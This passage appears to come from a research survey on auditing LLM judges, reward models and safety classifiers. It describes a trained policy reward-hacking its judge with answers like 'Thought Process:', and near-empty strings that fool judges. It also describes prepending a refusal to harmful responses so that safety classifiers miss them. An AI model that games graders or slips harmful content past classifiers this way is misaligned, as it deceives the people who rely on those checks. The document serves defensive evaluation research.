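| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
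| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

The combined method's gains on MT-Bench for Claude and Gemini Flash remain statistically significant after correcting for testing 20 combinations. Flash, the cheaper Gemini model, ended with the highest agreement and cost about a tenth of a cent per comparison.

Swapping the order alone reduced every judge's agreement on LLMBar, by 1.5 to 11 points. Part of this loss comes from the scoring, which counts every tie as a mistake because each LLMBar pair has a better answer. A tie may still be a useful sign that the judge is unsure, so an auditor who sends ties to a person for review might prefer the swapped version. When the judge must pick a winner, step-by-step reasoning is safer because it never lowered agreement on either set.

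Zhou and colleagues instead retrained judges with extra examples in which the losing response had the attribute. This cut the flip rate of a 7-billion-parameter judge from 26.9% to 10.8%. However, the judge had been less accurate on the edited pairs than on the originals before retraining, and afterward it was more accurate on them (77.4% versus 72.1%). In most of the edited pairs, only the worse response has the attribute, so the judge may have overcorrected, as retrained reward models can. To detect this, the auditor also needs pairs in which the better response has the attribute.

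### How far to trust a judge's reasons

A judge can explain its verdict, but the explanation may leave out what influenced it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested this by changing information that should not affect the verdict. In most of the experiments, a language model wrote two paraphrases of the same summary. The judge received them without labels, with one labelled as coming from a language model and the other from an older method, with those labels reversed, or with an official-looking but meaningless badge. Because the texts stayed the same, any systematic change in the verdict or explanation came from the label or badge.

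Five small open models served as judges and, with a plain prompt, almost never recognised that the two summaries were equivalent. When they saw false labels first and then the correct ones, they changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. Even when the verdict stayed the same, some explanations followed the labels. For Mistral 7B, about 43% of the explanations for unchanged verdicts matched the label's implications, compared with 10% or less for three of the other judges.

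Tapwal and colleagues also tried a stricter procedure, in which the judge quotes evidence for each criterion and then bases its scores only on those notes, which it can no longer edit. Revealing the correct labels then changed only 5% to 22% of verdicts. Padding one summary moved at most 2% of verdicts towards it, compared with 4% to 11% under the plain prompt. But the judges declared far more ties. A judge that always declared a tie would pass these tests perfectly, so the procedure also needs testing on pairs with a real difference in quality.

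Asking the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency without fixing the evidence first made them more susceptible to padding, which moved 9% to 14% of verdicts. This seems to contradict Soumik's results for step-by-step reasoning. The difference in model size may explain this, and so may the output format. The printed template puts the verdict before the explanation, and because a language model writes in order, the explanation can't have influenced the verdict.

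Reasons written before the verdict can influence it, but an auditor still has to check whether they did. One direct test is to reverse a key claim in the judge's notes and see whether the verdict changes. Tapwal and colleagues did not run this test. They call stability under irrelevant changes necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations, and they report no confidence intervals.

Some newer systems separate the explanation from the decision. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes a safety classifier that decides first and writes out its reasoning only on request. The classifier learned to reproduce another model's explanations, and the text it writes never affects the decision. An auditor can use such explanations to choose what to test. If a judge praises an answer's bullet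 points, the auditor can remove them and see whether the score changes. Formatting may still affect the score when the judge doesn't mention it.

### Identity words and dialect in toxicity classifiers

Controlled edits have a longer history with toxicity classifiers, which websites use to find abusive comments. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) studied a classifier at Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". They wrote templates for harmless and abusive sentences, inserted different identity terms and compared the error rates for each term. The test set had 77,000 examples, half of them toxic.

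The problem came from the training data. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If about 9.6% of comments were toxic, as in the test data, roughly 58% of those containing the word were toxic. The classifier had learned that association but not when it applied. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected terms harmlessly. This improved the classifier's ranking of the template sentences without noticeably affecting its general performance. Adding the same number of random passages did not help.

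Two years later, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) reported that a later Jigsaw model was less biased around identity terms but still somewhat biased. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019) gave an example in which changing "straight" to "gay" in "Some people are straight" changed the verdict from non-toxic to toxic.

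Dialect is harder to test because an auditor can't change it by replacing one word. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) instead looked for features of African American English in existing training data. They found that annotators who missed differences in dialect were more likely to label tweets with these features offensive. Classifiers trained on those labels flagged these tweets up to twice as often as others. A benchmark labelled in the same way would count many of these false alarms as correct.

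HateCheck (Röttger et al., 2021) groups its tests by what a classifier should be able to do, such as distinguish a hateful statement from a sentence that quotes it to condemn it. A developer learns more from separate results for each ability than from one accuracy figure.

### The end of Perspective API

Jigsaw offered its classifier to the public as Perspective API, which at its peak handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the API's last day of service. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it. They report that even after years of audits, the API still raised false alarms on reclaimed slurs and African American English, and its scores still differed greatly between languages. One abusive word scored 0.10 in Hindi, while the same insult in English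 scored 0.97.

The service also had features that could mislead an auditor. It scored only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit, so an edit after that point would have seemed to have no effect. Jigsaw retrained the model without labelling the versions. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. An auditor who scored the original sentences one month and the edited ones the next could have mistaken the effect of an update for bias.

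Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts, so researchers can still compare new classifiers with Perspective. But once the service closes, nobody outside Jigsaw can score a newly edited sentence. The main open alternative, Detoxify, was trained on data that Jigsaw published, so it may share some of Perspective's faults.

### When a refusal hides a harmful answer

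Newer safety classifiers, which check chatbot responses, have learned a similar shortcut. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) added a short refusal to harmful responses without changing the harmful content, so the correct label was still "harmful". They tested nine classifiers and counted how often at least one of three refusals changed the label from harmful to harmless. As a control, they repeated the test with three sentences that contained no refusal.

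The table shows the results for the five classifiers with known training data, with the sentence placed at the start of the response:

| Classifier | Refusals in its training data | Missed after adding a refusal | Missed after adding a control sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | All labelled harmless | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | Over 99% labelled harmless | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | Over 99% labelled harmless | 16.0% | 5.7% |
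| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Supplemented with other kinds of harmless response | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Supplemented with other kinds of harmless response | 4.9% | 3.6% |

These figures understate the effect on WildGuard because they are shares of all harmful responses, including those it missed even before the edit. It originally caught 67.4% of the harmful responses, so adding a refusal undid 56% of its correct detections. On a second test set, a refusal at the end hid 59.4% of harmful responses.

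The likely cause is that developers often collect harmless responses from chatbots that refuse dangerous requests, and harmful ones from chatbots without safety training. WildGuard's data contained 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled harmless. A classifier trained on such data can do well by detecting refusals and ignoring the text that follows them.

The control sentences make it unlikely that added text alone caused the flips. More complete refusals also had stronger effects. The evidence about training data is weaker because the classifiers also differ in other ways. Training the same model on both kinds of data would isolate the effect of the data. Four classifiers with undisclosed training data also had the flaw, with 6% to 18% of harmful responses hidden in the first test. Smaller models were generally more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family.

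### Harmless questions with alarming words

Classifiers can also flag harmless questions that contain an alarming word. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024) tests chatbots for this problem with harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, and an auditor can run the same kind of test on a safety classifier. For example, the classifier should not flag "How do I kill a frozen program on my laptop?" just because it contains a violent verb.

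The harmless questions need harmful counterparts that use the same verb. Otherwise, a classifier that ignores the verb, or never flags anything, would pass the test. A classifier that flags both versions is probably reacting to the verb, and one that flags neither may be missing the threat.

If a classifier raises no false alarms on 250 independent questions of this kind, the rule of three implies that its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.2%. People who often ask such questions, such as nurses or crime writers, could therefore be blocked from time to time.

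### What a threshold hides

An edit can change a classifier's score substantially without changing the label. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) gives toxicity scores for "I hate" followed by each of four celebrities' names: 0.90 for Justin Timberlake, 0.80 for Katy Perry, 0.74 for Taylor Swift and 0.69 for Rihanna. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags all four sentences, and an auditor who sees only labels finds no difference. With a threshold of 0.7, which researchers have used with Perspective, only the sentence about Rihanna passes.

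The flip rate therefore depends on both the size of the bias and how many test texts are near the threshold. If an edit lowers every score by 0.2 but only 3% of the texts start less than 0.2 above the threshold, 3% of the labels change. A different threshold or a second edit could expose many more errors. Feng and colleagues counted only changed labels, so a classifier with few flips may still have been sensitive to refusals.

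Numeric scores can mislead too if an auditor examines each group separately. Dixon and colleagues constructed an example with comments about tall, average and short people. Within each group, a random toxic comment scored above a random harmless one 93% of the time. But both toxic and harmless comments about short people scored higher than those about the other groups, so the figure fell to 79% when the groups were combined. A single threshold would wrongly flag harmless comments about short people more often than harmless comments about the others.

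An auditor without access to scores can recover some of this information by testing texts of increasing severity. Suppose the auditor writes ten versions of an insult, from mild to vicious, and the classifier flags the sixth through the tenth. If adding an identity term makes it flag the fourth and fifth as well, the term has the same effect as two steps of severity. Testing only the mildest or the most vicious version, with and without the term, would have shown no effect.

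## Searching for flaws nobody has listed

A bias probe can find only a bias that someone has thought to test. Skywork-V2-8B, the top model in RewardBench 2's ranking, often scores text higher when it has triple spaces between words, a bias few auditors would check for. Researchers have begun to automate the search. One method has a language model suggest biases and test them, another scores every possible one-word answer, and two more train a model to describe a reward model's preferences in words.

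### A language model suggests biases and tests them

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define a bias by two measurements. For an attribute A, such as bold text, they compare each response with a version that a language model has rewritten to include it:

R(A) = average of (score with A − score without A)

J(A) = share of pairs in which a judge prefers the version with A, counting a tie as half

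An attribute is a bias if the reward model prefers it (R(A) > 0) and the judge doesn't (J(A) < 0.5). The judge is Claude Sonnet 4.5, used in place of people because they would cost more.

The search runs separately on each of 20 topics, such as Python debugging, political opinions and conspiracy theories:

1. A language model writes prompts on the topic, six open models answer them, and the reward model scores the answers.
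2. A language model reads several answers to one prompt, with their scores, and lists attributes that distinguish the high-scoring ones. The prompt reverses the scores, so that the model looks for what "bad" answers have in common and suggests less attractive attributes. It also doesn't mention reward model biases, because the model might then just list the famous ones.
3. After merging similar suggestions, the program tests up to 64 candidates. GPT-5 mini adds each attribute to existing answers while changing as little else as possible, and the program measures R(A) and J(A).
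4. The program keeps the 16 candidates with the best combinations of a high R(A) and a low J(A).
5. A language model writes four variations of each survivor, and the testing and selection repeat. Ten candidates remain after five rounds.

A search that tries hundreds of candidates will find some that look like biases only by chance. Wang and colleagues therefore retested the remaining candidates on new prompts, using three rewriting models and correcting for the number of tests, and then removed duplicates and harmless attributes by hand. This left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. On a final set of unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 were significant for both the reward model and the judge.

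Using three rewriters was important. On requests for TikTok ideas, long bullet points seemed to raise the score by 6.4 points when GPT-5 mini did the rewriting, as it had during the search. With the other two rewriters, the score rose by only 0.3 and 1.0 points. The search had probably found something peculiar to GPT-5 mini's rewrites.

### Triple spaces and invented quotations

The table shows five of the ten confirmed biases. The ranges cover the three rewriters.

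| Topic | Added attribute | Change in score | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political opinions | Triple spaces between words | +1.0 to +1.3 | 2% |
| Made-up events | A quotation from a named official or agency, with no source | +1.1 to +1.3 | 8% to 18% |
| The chatbot's own consciousness | A claim to "continuously learn" | +0.6 to +1.0 | 11% to 12% |
| Conspiracy theories | Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | +2.5 to +3.2 | 17% to 26% |
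| Unethical requests | A description of mistakes that get people caught | +0.1 to +1.9 | 21% to 57% |

The effect of triple spaces depends heavily on the topic. They raised the average score by 2.4 points when users asked about conspiracy theories and lowered it by 3.7 points in workplace emails. The effect was clearly positive in 11 topics and clearly negative in 7. Averaged over all 20, it was less than 0.1 points, so an auditor who pooled the topics would have seen almost no effect. Similarly, adding a list raised the score by 2.3 points in how-to guides but made no difference on a broad mixture of prompts.

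The invented quotations led Wang and colleagues to a more general bias. They wrote a new attribute by hand, asking for specific false details about an event that never happened, and tested it in the same way. The false details raised the score by 2.5 points on average, but the judge preferred the responses containing them only 16% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 2.5-point gap means the higher-scoring response has a 92% chance of being preferred. An attribute found by a search may therefore be one case of a wider problem, and an auditor should read the rewritten pairs before naming the bias.

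Some of the other results may have a different explanation. In many of the printed examples, the original answer is a bare refusal such as "I can't help with that", and the rewrite adds a sentence to it. The reward model may give very short refusals low scores and raise the score for almost any relevant addition. An auditor could check this by adding a neutral sentence of the same length instead. Some readers would also disagree with the judge and prefer a refusal with advice about distress to a refusal alone.

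The rewriting also has a weakness, because Wang and colleagues compared each rewrite with the original answer rather than a second rewrite. The unintended corrections that Reber and colleagues described could therefore affect the results. These corrections are unlikely to explain the finding about triple spaces, since the three rewriters gave nearly the same result and a program could make the edit exactly.

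### Does refining the candidates help?

The search reached the triple spaces in three steps. One sampled answer contained a typo, so the language model suggested "minor spelling or typographical errors", which lowered the reward model's score. The next variation, repeated words, lowered it further, but the judge never preferred it, which was probably enough to keep it in the search. The third, extra spacing, raised the score by 0.9 points. A search that tested only the first suggestions would have missed it.

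To see whether such refinement helps in general, Wang and colleagues compared three searches that each tested 320 candidates per topic. One ran for five rounds, another for three rounds with more variations per round, and the third tested everything in a single batch. The single batch also included variations of the first suggestions, but a language model wrote them before seeing any results. The five-round search did best and the single batch did worst, judged by the strength and variety of the confirmed biases.

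The evidence is thin because each search was run only once and only six topics produced any confirmed biases. Search methods may also need different amounts of computing to produce the same number of candidates. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) finds that independent attempts at problems in mathematics and system optimisation can often match this kind of refinement while generating a fraction of the text. An auditor with a fixed budget should therefore also try a single large batch of independent candidates.

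### Scoring every one-word answer

A language model can suggest only biases that it can describe, and usually ones that show up in the answers it reads. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoided this limit by using ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They tested each model's entire vocabulary, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer code. They then sorted the answers by score.

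They first found that similar reward models can favor very different answers. A small Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest to slurs and words for violence. A Llama-based model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest, and most of its lowest-scoring answers were fragments of code.

The second finding was that all ten models gave most answers low scores that were close together, and a few answers far higher scores. The models therefore distinguish more finely among good answers than among bad ones. This suits a policy that is learning to write the best answer, but it could be a problem if the policy is supposed to learn from the scores which bad answers are dangerous.

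Third, when Christian and colleagues asked for the worst thing ever, the ranking was not simply the reverse of the ranking for the best. Noncommittal answers such as "depends" scored well on both questions, and many code fragments scored badly on both. The models also tended to distinguish more finely among positive words when the question was positive and among negative words when it was negative, although only half of them showed the second effect clearly.

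The fourth and weakest finding was that common words tend to score higher than rare ones. Positive words are more common in English, which could explain this, so Christian and colleagues adjusted for how positive each word was. The effect then remained significant in eight of the ten models for "worst", five for "greatest" and two for "best".

The most worrying results involved names for groups of people. In the Llama-based model, "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score of all the answers. Naming any group is a strange reply to the question, so a low score alone wouldn't show bias, but it is harder to excuse a score below almost every meaningless fragment in the vocabulary.

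Christian and colleagues also compared the models with people, using data from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. The data covered more than 7,000 things and 1.8 million choices. Visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the ten reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. The visitors were volunteers who saw pictures and may not represent people in general, so the exact ranks mean little, but a gap this large needs an explanation.

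Christian and colleagues suggest that training a model to be harmless caused the problem, because names for minority groups appear more often in rejected responses than in preferred ones. If so, this is the same mistake that Jigsaw's toxicity classifier made with the word "gay". Christian and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they note that such causes are hard to establish because developers poorly document how they trained the models. Comparing scores for the names of many groups under the same question would show whether the models score minorities in particular lower or any mention of a group.

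On average, two reward models put a pair of EloEverything items in the same order about 78% of the time, while a reward model and the visitors agreed about 65% of the time. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Some of these differences come from the language models that developers start from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study of ten leading open reward models, found that reward models inherit some of their values from the pretrained model they are built on. An auditor who finds a bias in one reward model should therefore look for it in others built on the same model.

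These models normally score much longer answers, so a strange ranking of one-word answers may never affect a chatbot that writes paragraphs. The method also doesn't extend to longer answers, because a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens gives 66 billion two-token answers, too many to score. For these, Christian and colleagues had to use an algorithm that looks for extreme scores without trying every answer, and it needs access to the model's weights.

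### Writing a rubric that imitates the reward model

OpenAI's Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO) is meant to give an overall picture of what a reward model rewards, which a list of individual biases doesn't provide. Sodhi and colleagues train a language model to write a rubric that makes an LLM judge choose the same responses as the reward model. If the judge's choices match, the rubric should describe in plain words what the reward model rewards.

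The training minimises the average disagreement between the two, measured as the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the reward model's probability that the first response is better and q is the judge's, the divergence for one pair is

KL = p ln(p / q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

Suppose p is 0.88. The divergence is 0 if the judge also outputs 0.88, 0.33 if it outputs 0.5, and 1.51 if it outputs 0.12. A rubric therefore loses little when the judge is unsure and much more when it is confidently wrong.

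In each training step, the language model writes several rubrics, and a judge applies each one to a set of response pairs. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to write rubrics like those that matched the reward model best. Finally, the program adds notes on what worked and what didn't to the next step's instructions.

Sodhi and colleagues applied this to two reward models. They had trained one on the choices of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users (population A) and the other on the choices of experts who knew OpenAI's policies well (population B).

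| | Rubric for population A | Rubric for population B |
|---|---|---|
| Main priorities | Relevance and concrete results, such as code or lists | The exact answer requested, and accuracy |
| Errors | Tolerates minor inaccuracies in a concrete answer | Penalises invented details and false claims such as "email sent" |
| The user's assumptions | Accepts them and confirms them confidently | Asks a specific question if something important is missing |
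| Refusals | May penalise caution and refusing to guess | Prefers short refusals |

The first rubric describes a reward model that could teach a chatbot to sound helpful while making things up. The two populations also saw different prompts and responses, so the contrast isn't purely about people's tastes.

Rubrics for population A reached about 76% accuracy on held-out pairs. When Sodhi and colleagues trained rubrics on users' original choices instead of the reward model's scores, accuracy was about 64%. They suggest that the reward model averages out the noise in individual choices, which makes its preferences easier to describe. But if both figures measure agreement with the reward model, as their other accuracy figures do, the comparison favours the rubrics trained on its scores.

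Even at 76% agreement, the judge and the reward model disagree on about one pair in four, and the rubric leaves out whatever decides those pairs. It could easily miss a preference for triple spaces. A judge may also agree with the reward model because of its own preferences rather than the rubric. An auditor can measure this by running the judge with no rubric, and can test a single line of the rubric by deleting it and checking whether agreement falls.

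OpenAI had a reward model for web pages, trained on people's judgments of which page looked better. The raters' rubric gave most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to whether the page worked. In one pair, the model preferred the page with the better layout, though its buttons were broken. The rubric helps explain this choice, because the model had learned what its raters were asked to judge. The developers therefore need a separate test for working buttons more than they need to correct the model.

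Biddulph and Carroll use a similar idea to expose flaws in a reward function. They revise a chatbot's instructions, leaving its weights unchanged, until the chatbot earns a high reward. If the reward function has a loophole, the revised instructions describe in plain language how to exploit it.

### Training a model to explain individual scores

A rubric describes a reward model's overall preferences but may not explain why it preferred a particular answer. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained small language models to suggest reasons for individual choices, using the reward model's own scores to check them:

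1. GPT-4o reads about 4,800 pairs of responses and suggests why the reward model scored one higher. A small model learns to imitate these explanations.
2. The small model suggests several reasons for each of 4,000 more pairs. For each reason, such as "uses bullet points", GPT-5.4 mini adds the attribute to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one.
3. The reward model scores the edited responses. A reason passes if adding the attribute raises the score and removing it lowers the score.
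4. The small model trains on reasons that passed and reasons that failed, and becomes more likely to suggest the kind that pass.

In one example, the reward model RM-Mistral-7B scored two wrong answers to the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is v = −1. It gave 4.8 points to a worked solution that ended with v = 24 and 2.4 points to a bare answer of v = 4. The trained explainer's hypothesis was that the step-by-step explanation raised the score. Adding steps to the short answer raised its score by 1.3 points, and removing them from the long one lowered it by 3.6, so the reward model was apparently rewarding the appearance of careful work.

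He and colleagues tested three explainers on each of three reward models. Depending on the combination, 38% to 48% of the reasons passed both tests, compared with 35% to 38% for reasons that GPT-4o suggested without this training. The training helps, but more than half of the reasons still fail at least one test. Some may also pass by luck, because any change in the right direction counts, however small.

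To look for biases, He and colleagues took 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B. They kept only the reasons that passed both tests on pairs where the reward model disagreed with human labellers. GPT-5.5 then grouped these reasons into six biases: padding, impressive-sounding language, repeating the user's details, covering more than the user asked, sounding decisive, and adding precise-looking estimates of uncertainty. Padding and decisiveness were already familiar, but few researchers would have thought to test for made-up confidence ranges.

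They then used GPT-4o to add these biases to rejected responses, and retrained each reward model on the results mixed with ordinary preference pairs. To separate the effect of the new pairs from that of extra training, they retrained another copy on the same amount of ordinary data. The table gives scores on RewardHackBench, which tests whether reward models fall for superficial tricks:

| Reward model | Original | Retrained on ordinary pairs | Retrained with the added biases |
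|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

More than half of the improvement came from extra training on ordinary data. Knowing the biases added about 3 points for the two weaker models and almost nothing for the Skywork model. The added biases always appeared in the losing response, so this retraining could overcorrect, as earlier attempts to remove bias did.

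### Searches for hidden biases in judges

An LLM judge can explain its mistakes, and a search can use those explanations to find new flaws. *BiasScope* (2026) starts with a list of known biases, adds them to pairs of responses, and asks a judge to choose between the responses in each pair. When the judge chooses wrongly, it has to explain its choice. A second model reads the explanations and suggests new biases. The program tests these on a separate set of pairs and adds those that have an effect to the list for the next round.

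Explanations can also leave out the real cause. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for influences that seven language models didn't mention when making hiring, loan and university admission decisions. Their program reports a bias only if changing an attribute significantly changes the decisions and the model's written reasoning doesn't give that attribute as a justification. It found unmentioned effects of Spanish fluency and formal writing, as well as effects of gender and race that researchers had already identified by hand. Finding the known biases again is some evidence that the search doesn't miss obvious ones.

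### Cost, access and coverage

The four methods for reward models need scores but not weights, so a company could let outside auditors run them without handing over the model.

| Method | Main cost | What it covers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Roughly 10,000 rewrites per topic, plus calls to a strong judge | Biases specific to a topic | Attributes absent from the sampled answers and from later variations |
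| Christian and colleagues | Up to 256,000 scores per question for each model, with no rewriting | Every one-word answer | Anything that needs a sentence |
| Sodhi and colleagues | About 1,000 training steps, with a judge applying every rubric to many pairs | Overall priorities in one domain | Rare or topic-specific preferences |
| He and colleagues | About 3.5 hours on one graphics processor for the smaller explainers, plus probably tens of thousands of rewrites | Reasons for individual choices | Biases that the sampled pairs don't show |

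Wang and colleagues studied only one reward model because judge calls were expensive. Their search confirmed no biases in most topics, but the model may still have some there. When they injected biases of their own, the first round of suggestions often missed an attribute that very few of the sampled answers contained.

None of these studies examined safety classifiers. The same kind of search could be run on a classifier that returns a score, but one that returns only a label would give the program little information about which candidates to refine.

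### Who decides what counts as a flaw

The reward model's scores can show whether it rewards an attribute, but not whether it should. Wang and colleagues use Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge that, so their search can't find a bias that the judge shares. Four of the five judges that Soumik tested strongly preferred markdown formatting. If the search used a judge with that preference, it would discard a reward model's excessive preference for markdown.

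Their definition also excludes attributes on which the judge is neutral. On Python questions, ending an answer with "Hope this helps!" raised the score by about 0.9 points. The judge was exactly neutral on this, so it didn't count as a bias, although a polite phrase with no information probably shouldn't raise the score of an answer about code. Wang and colleagues checked the final candidates by hand and published examples so readers could assess them. This can remove false discoveries but can't recover biases that the judge has already filtered out.

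He and colleagues rely partly on human labels to decide what counts as a flaw, since they keep a reason only if the reward model disagreed with people. Their search will therefore miss flattery if the labellers liked it as much as the reward model did. Language models also wrote the first explanations and selected the final biases, so the search may overlook attributes that those models can't easily put into words. ARGO may also overlook such attributes, but it lets whoever reads the rubric decide what counts as a flaw. Christian and colleagues need no second model to find strange scores, but people still have to pick out the important ones from hundreds of thousands.

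An auditor can depend less on one judge by repeating the search with a judge from another company and reading a sample of the candidates each judge rejected. Wang and colleagues also point out that their method works with any two models, even when neither is clearly better. An auditor could replace the judge with a second reward model and search for attributes that one model rewards and the other penalizes. People would then have to decide which model is right, but they would have a short list of specific disagreements to consider.

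## Inputs built to earn an undeserved score

Benchmarks and bias probes mostly measure how a scorer treats typical inputs. Worst-case testing asks how bad an input can be and still score well. For a reward model, the auditor wants to know

max r(x, y), taken over all responses y that deserve a low score

For a judge that only passes or fails answers, the equivalent is the highest pass rate any worthless answer can get. For a safety classifier, it is the lowest score any harmful exchange can get. An auditor can't try every possible text, so they learn only that the true worst case is at least as bad as the worst example they have found.

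### A chatbot that learned to answer "Thought Process:"

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a flaw they found by accident while training a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 30,000 questions. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged each response by comparing it with a reference answer. It output YES or NO, which became a reward of 1 or 0.

During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions. For 94% of them, its whole answer was "Thought Process:", and for another 3% it was "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of the answers correct, so a developer who saw only those verdicts would have thought the training had gone well.

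### Ten near-empty answers on five benchmarks

To find out whether other judges had the same flaw, Zhao and colleagues wrote ten answers with no content. Four were a space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each one as the answer to about 18,000 questions from five benchmarks. None of these answers deserved to pass, and the general-purpose judges were prompted to output NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete.

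The table shows how often seven judges accepted these answers, averaged over all ten. The last column gives the highest rate for any one answer on any one benchmark.

| Judge | Mixed subjects | NaturalReasoning | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH) | Olympiad-level maths (AIME) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 76.6% | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 62.3% | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% | 90.9% |
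| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 20.2% | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.2% | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% | 31.0% |
| General-Verifier | 4.6% | 6.1% | 9.4% | 13.8% | 14.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% | 37.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7% | 2.6% | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% | 57.7% |

A low rate on one benchmark doesn't mean the rate will be low on another. Claude Sonnet 4 never accepted a blank space on the mixed-subject questions, but it accepted one on 57.7% of the MATH problems.

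A low average acceptance rate can also hide a single answer that usually works. On AIME, General-Verifier, a model trained to check answers, rejected most of the ten almost every time. But it accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of the problems, and a policy in training can earn undeserved reward with only one such answer.

Ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal that a lone colon could earn an undeserved score. LLaMA3-70B was right on 92.5% of the items in VerifyBench, a human-labelled test for judges. Such tests contain real attempts at the questions, which almost never consist of only a colon.

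*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) had already shown a similar failure. A "null model", which returns the same irrelevant text whatever the question, could get high scores on AlpacaEval and other benchmarks graded by LLM judges. Those judges had to rate open-ended answers, while Zhao and colleagues' judges had the easier task of comparing an answer with a reference.

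### Why a larger judge can do worse

Zhao and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5 judges of different sizes. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, accepted the fewest near-empty answers, but it barely agreed with people on real ones (a Cohen's kappa of 0.10). The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters agreed well with people and accepted fairly few near-empty answers. The models with 32 and 72 billion parameters accepted more of them.

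They tentatively suggest that a large model solves the problem itself and then compares the reference with its own solution, overlooking the response. To test this, they removed the question from the prompt. The 72-billion-parameter judge's rate of undeserved passes fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so there must be another cause as well. Answers to many general questions also can't be graded without seeing the question.

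Asking the judges to reason step by step and taking a majority vote of five verdicts cut the larger judge's rate of undeserved passes on mixed subjects from 51.4% to 5.3%, but raised the smaller judge's rate on GSM8K from 12.8% to 87.6%. Developers who add reasoning to make a judge more careful therefore need to rerun the attack.

### Repairing the judge with truncated answers

To fix this, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 graded answers. They had GPT-4o-mini answer each one step by step and kept only the first sentence, such as "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median, and average". They labelled these fragments NO, made sure none matched the ten test answers, and trained a judge on the fragments together with the original set.

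Another team had already trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the original 160,000 answers, which makes it possible to separate the two effects:

| Judge | Average undeserved passes | Worst case | Accuracy on VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no extra training | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Trained on 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% |
| Trained on these and 20,000 fragments | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% |

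Ordinary practice at grading produced most of the improvement in the average. The fragments mattered more for the worst case and barely reduced accuracy.

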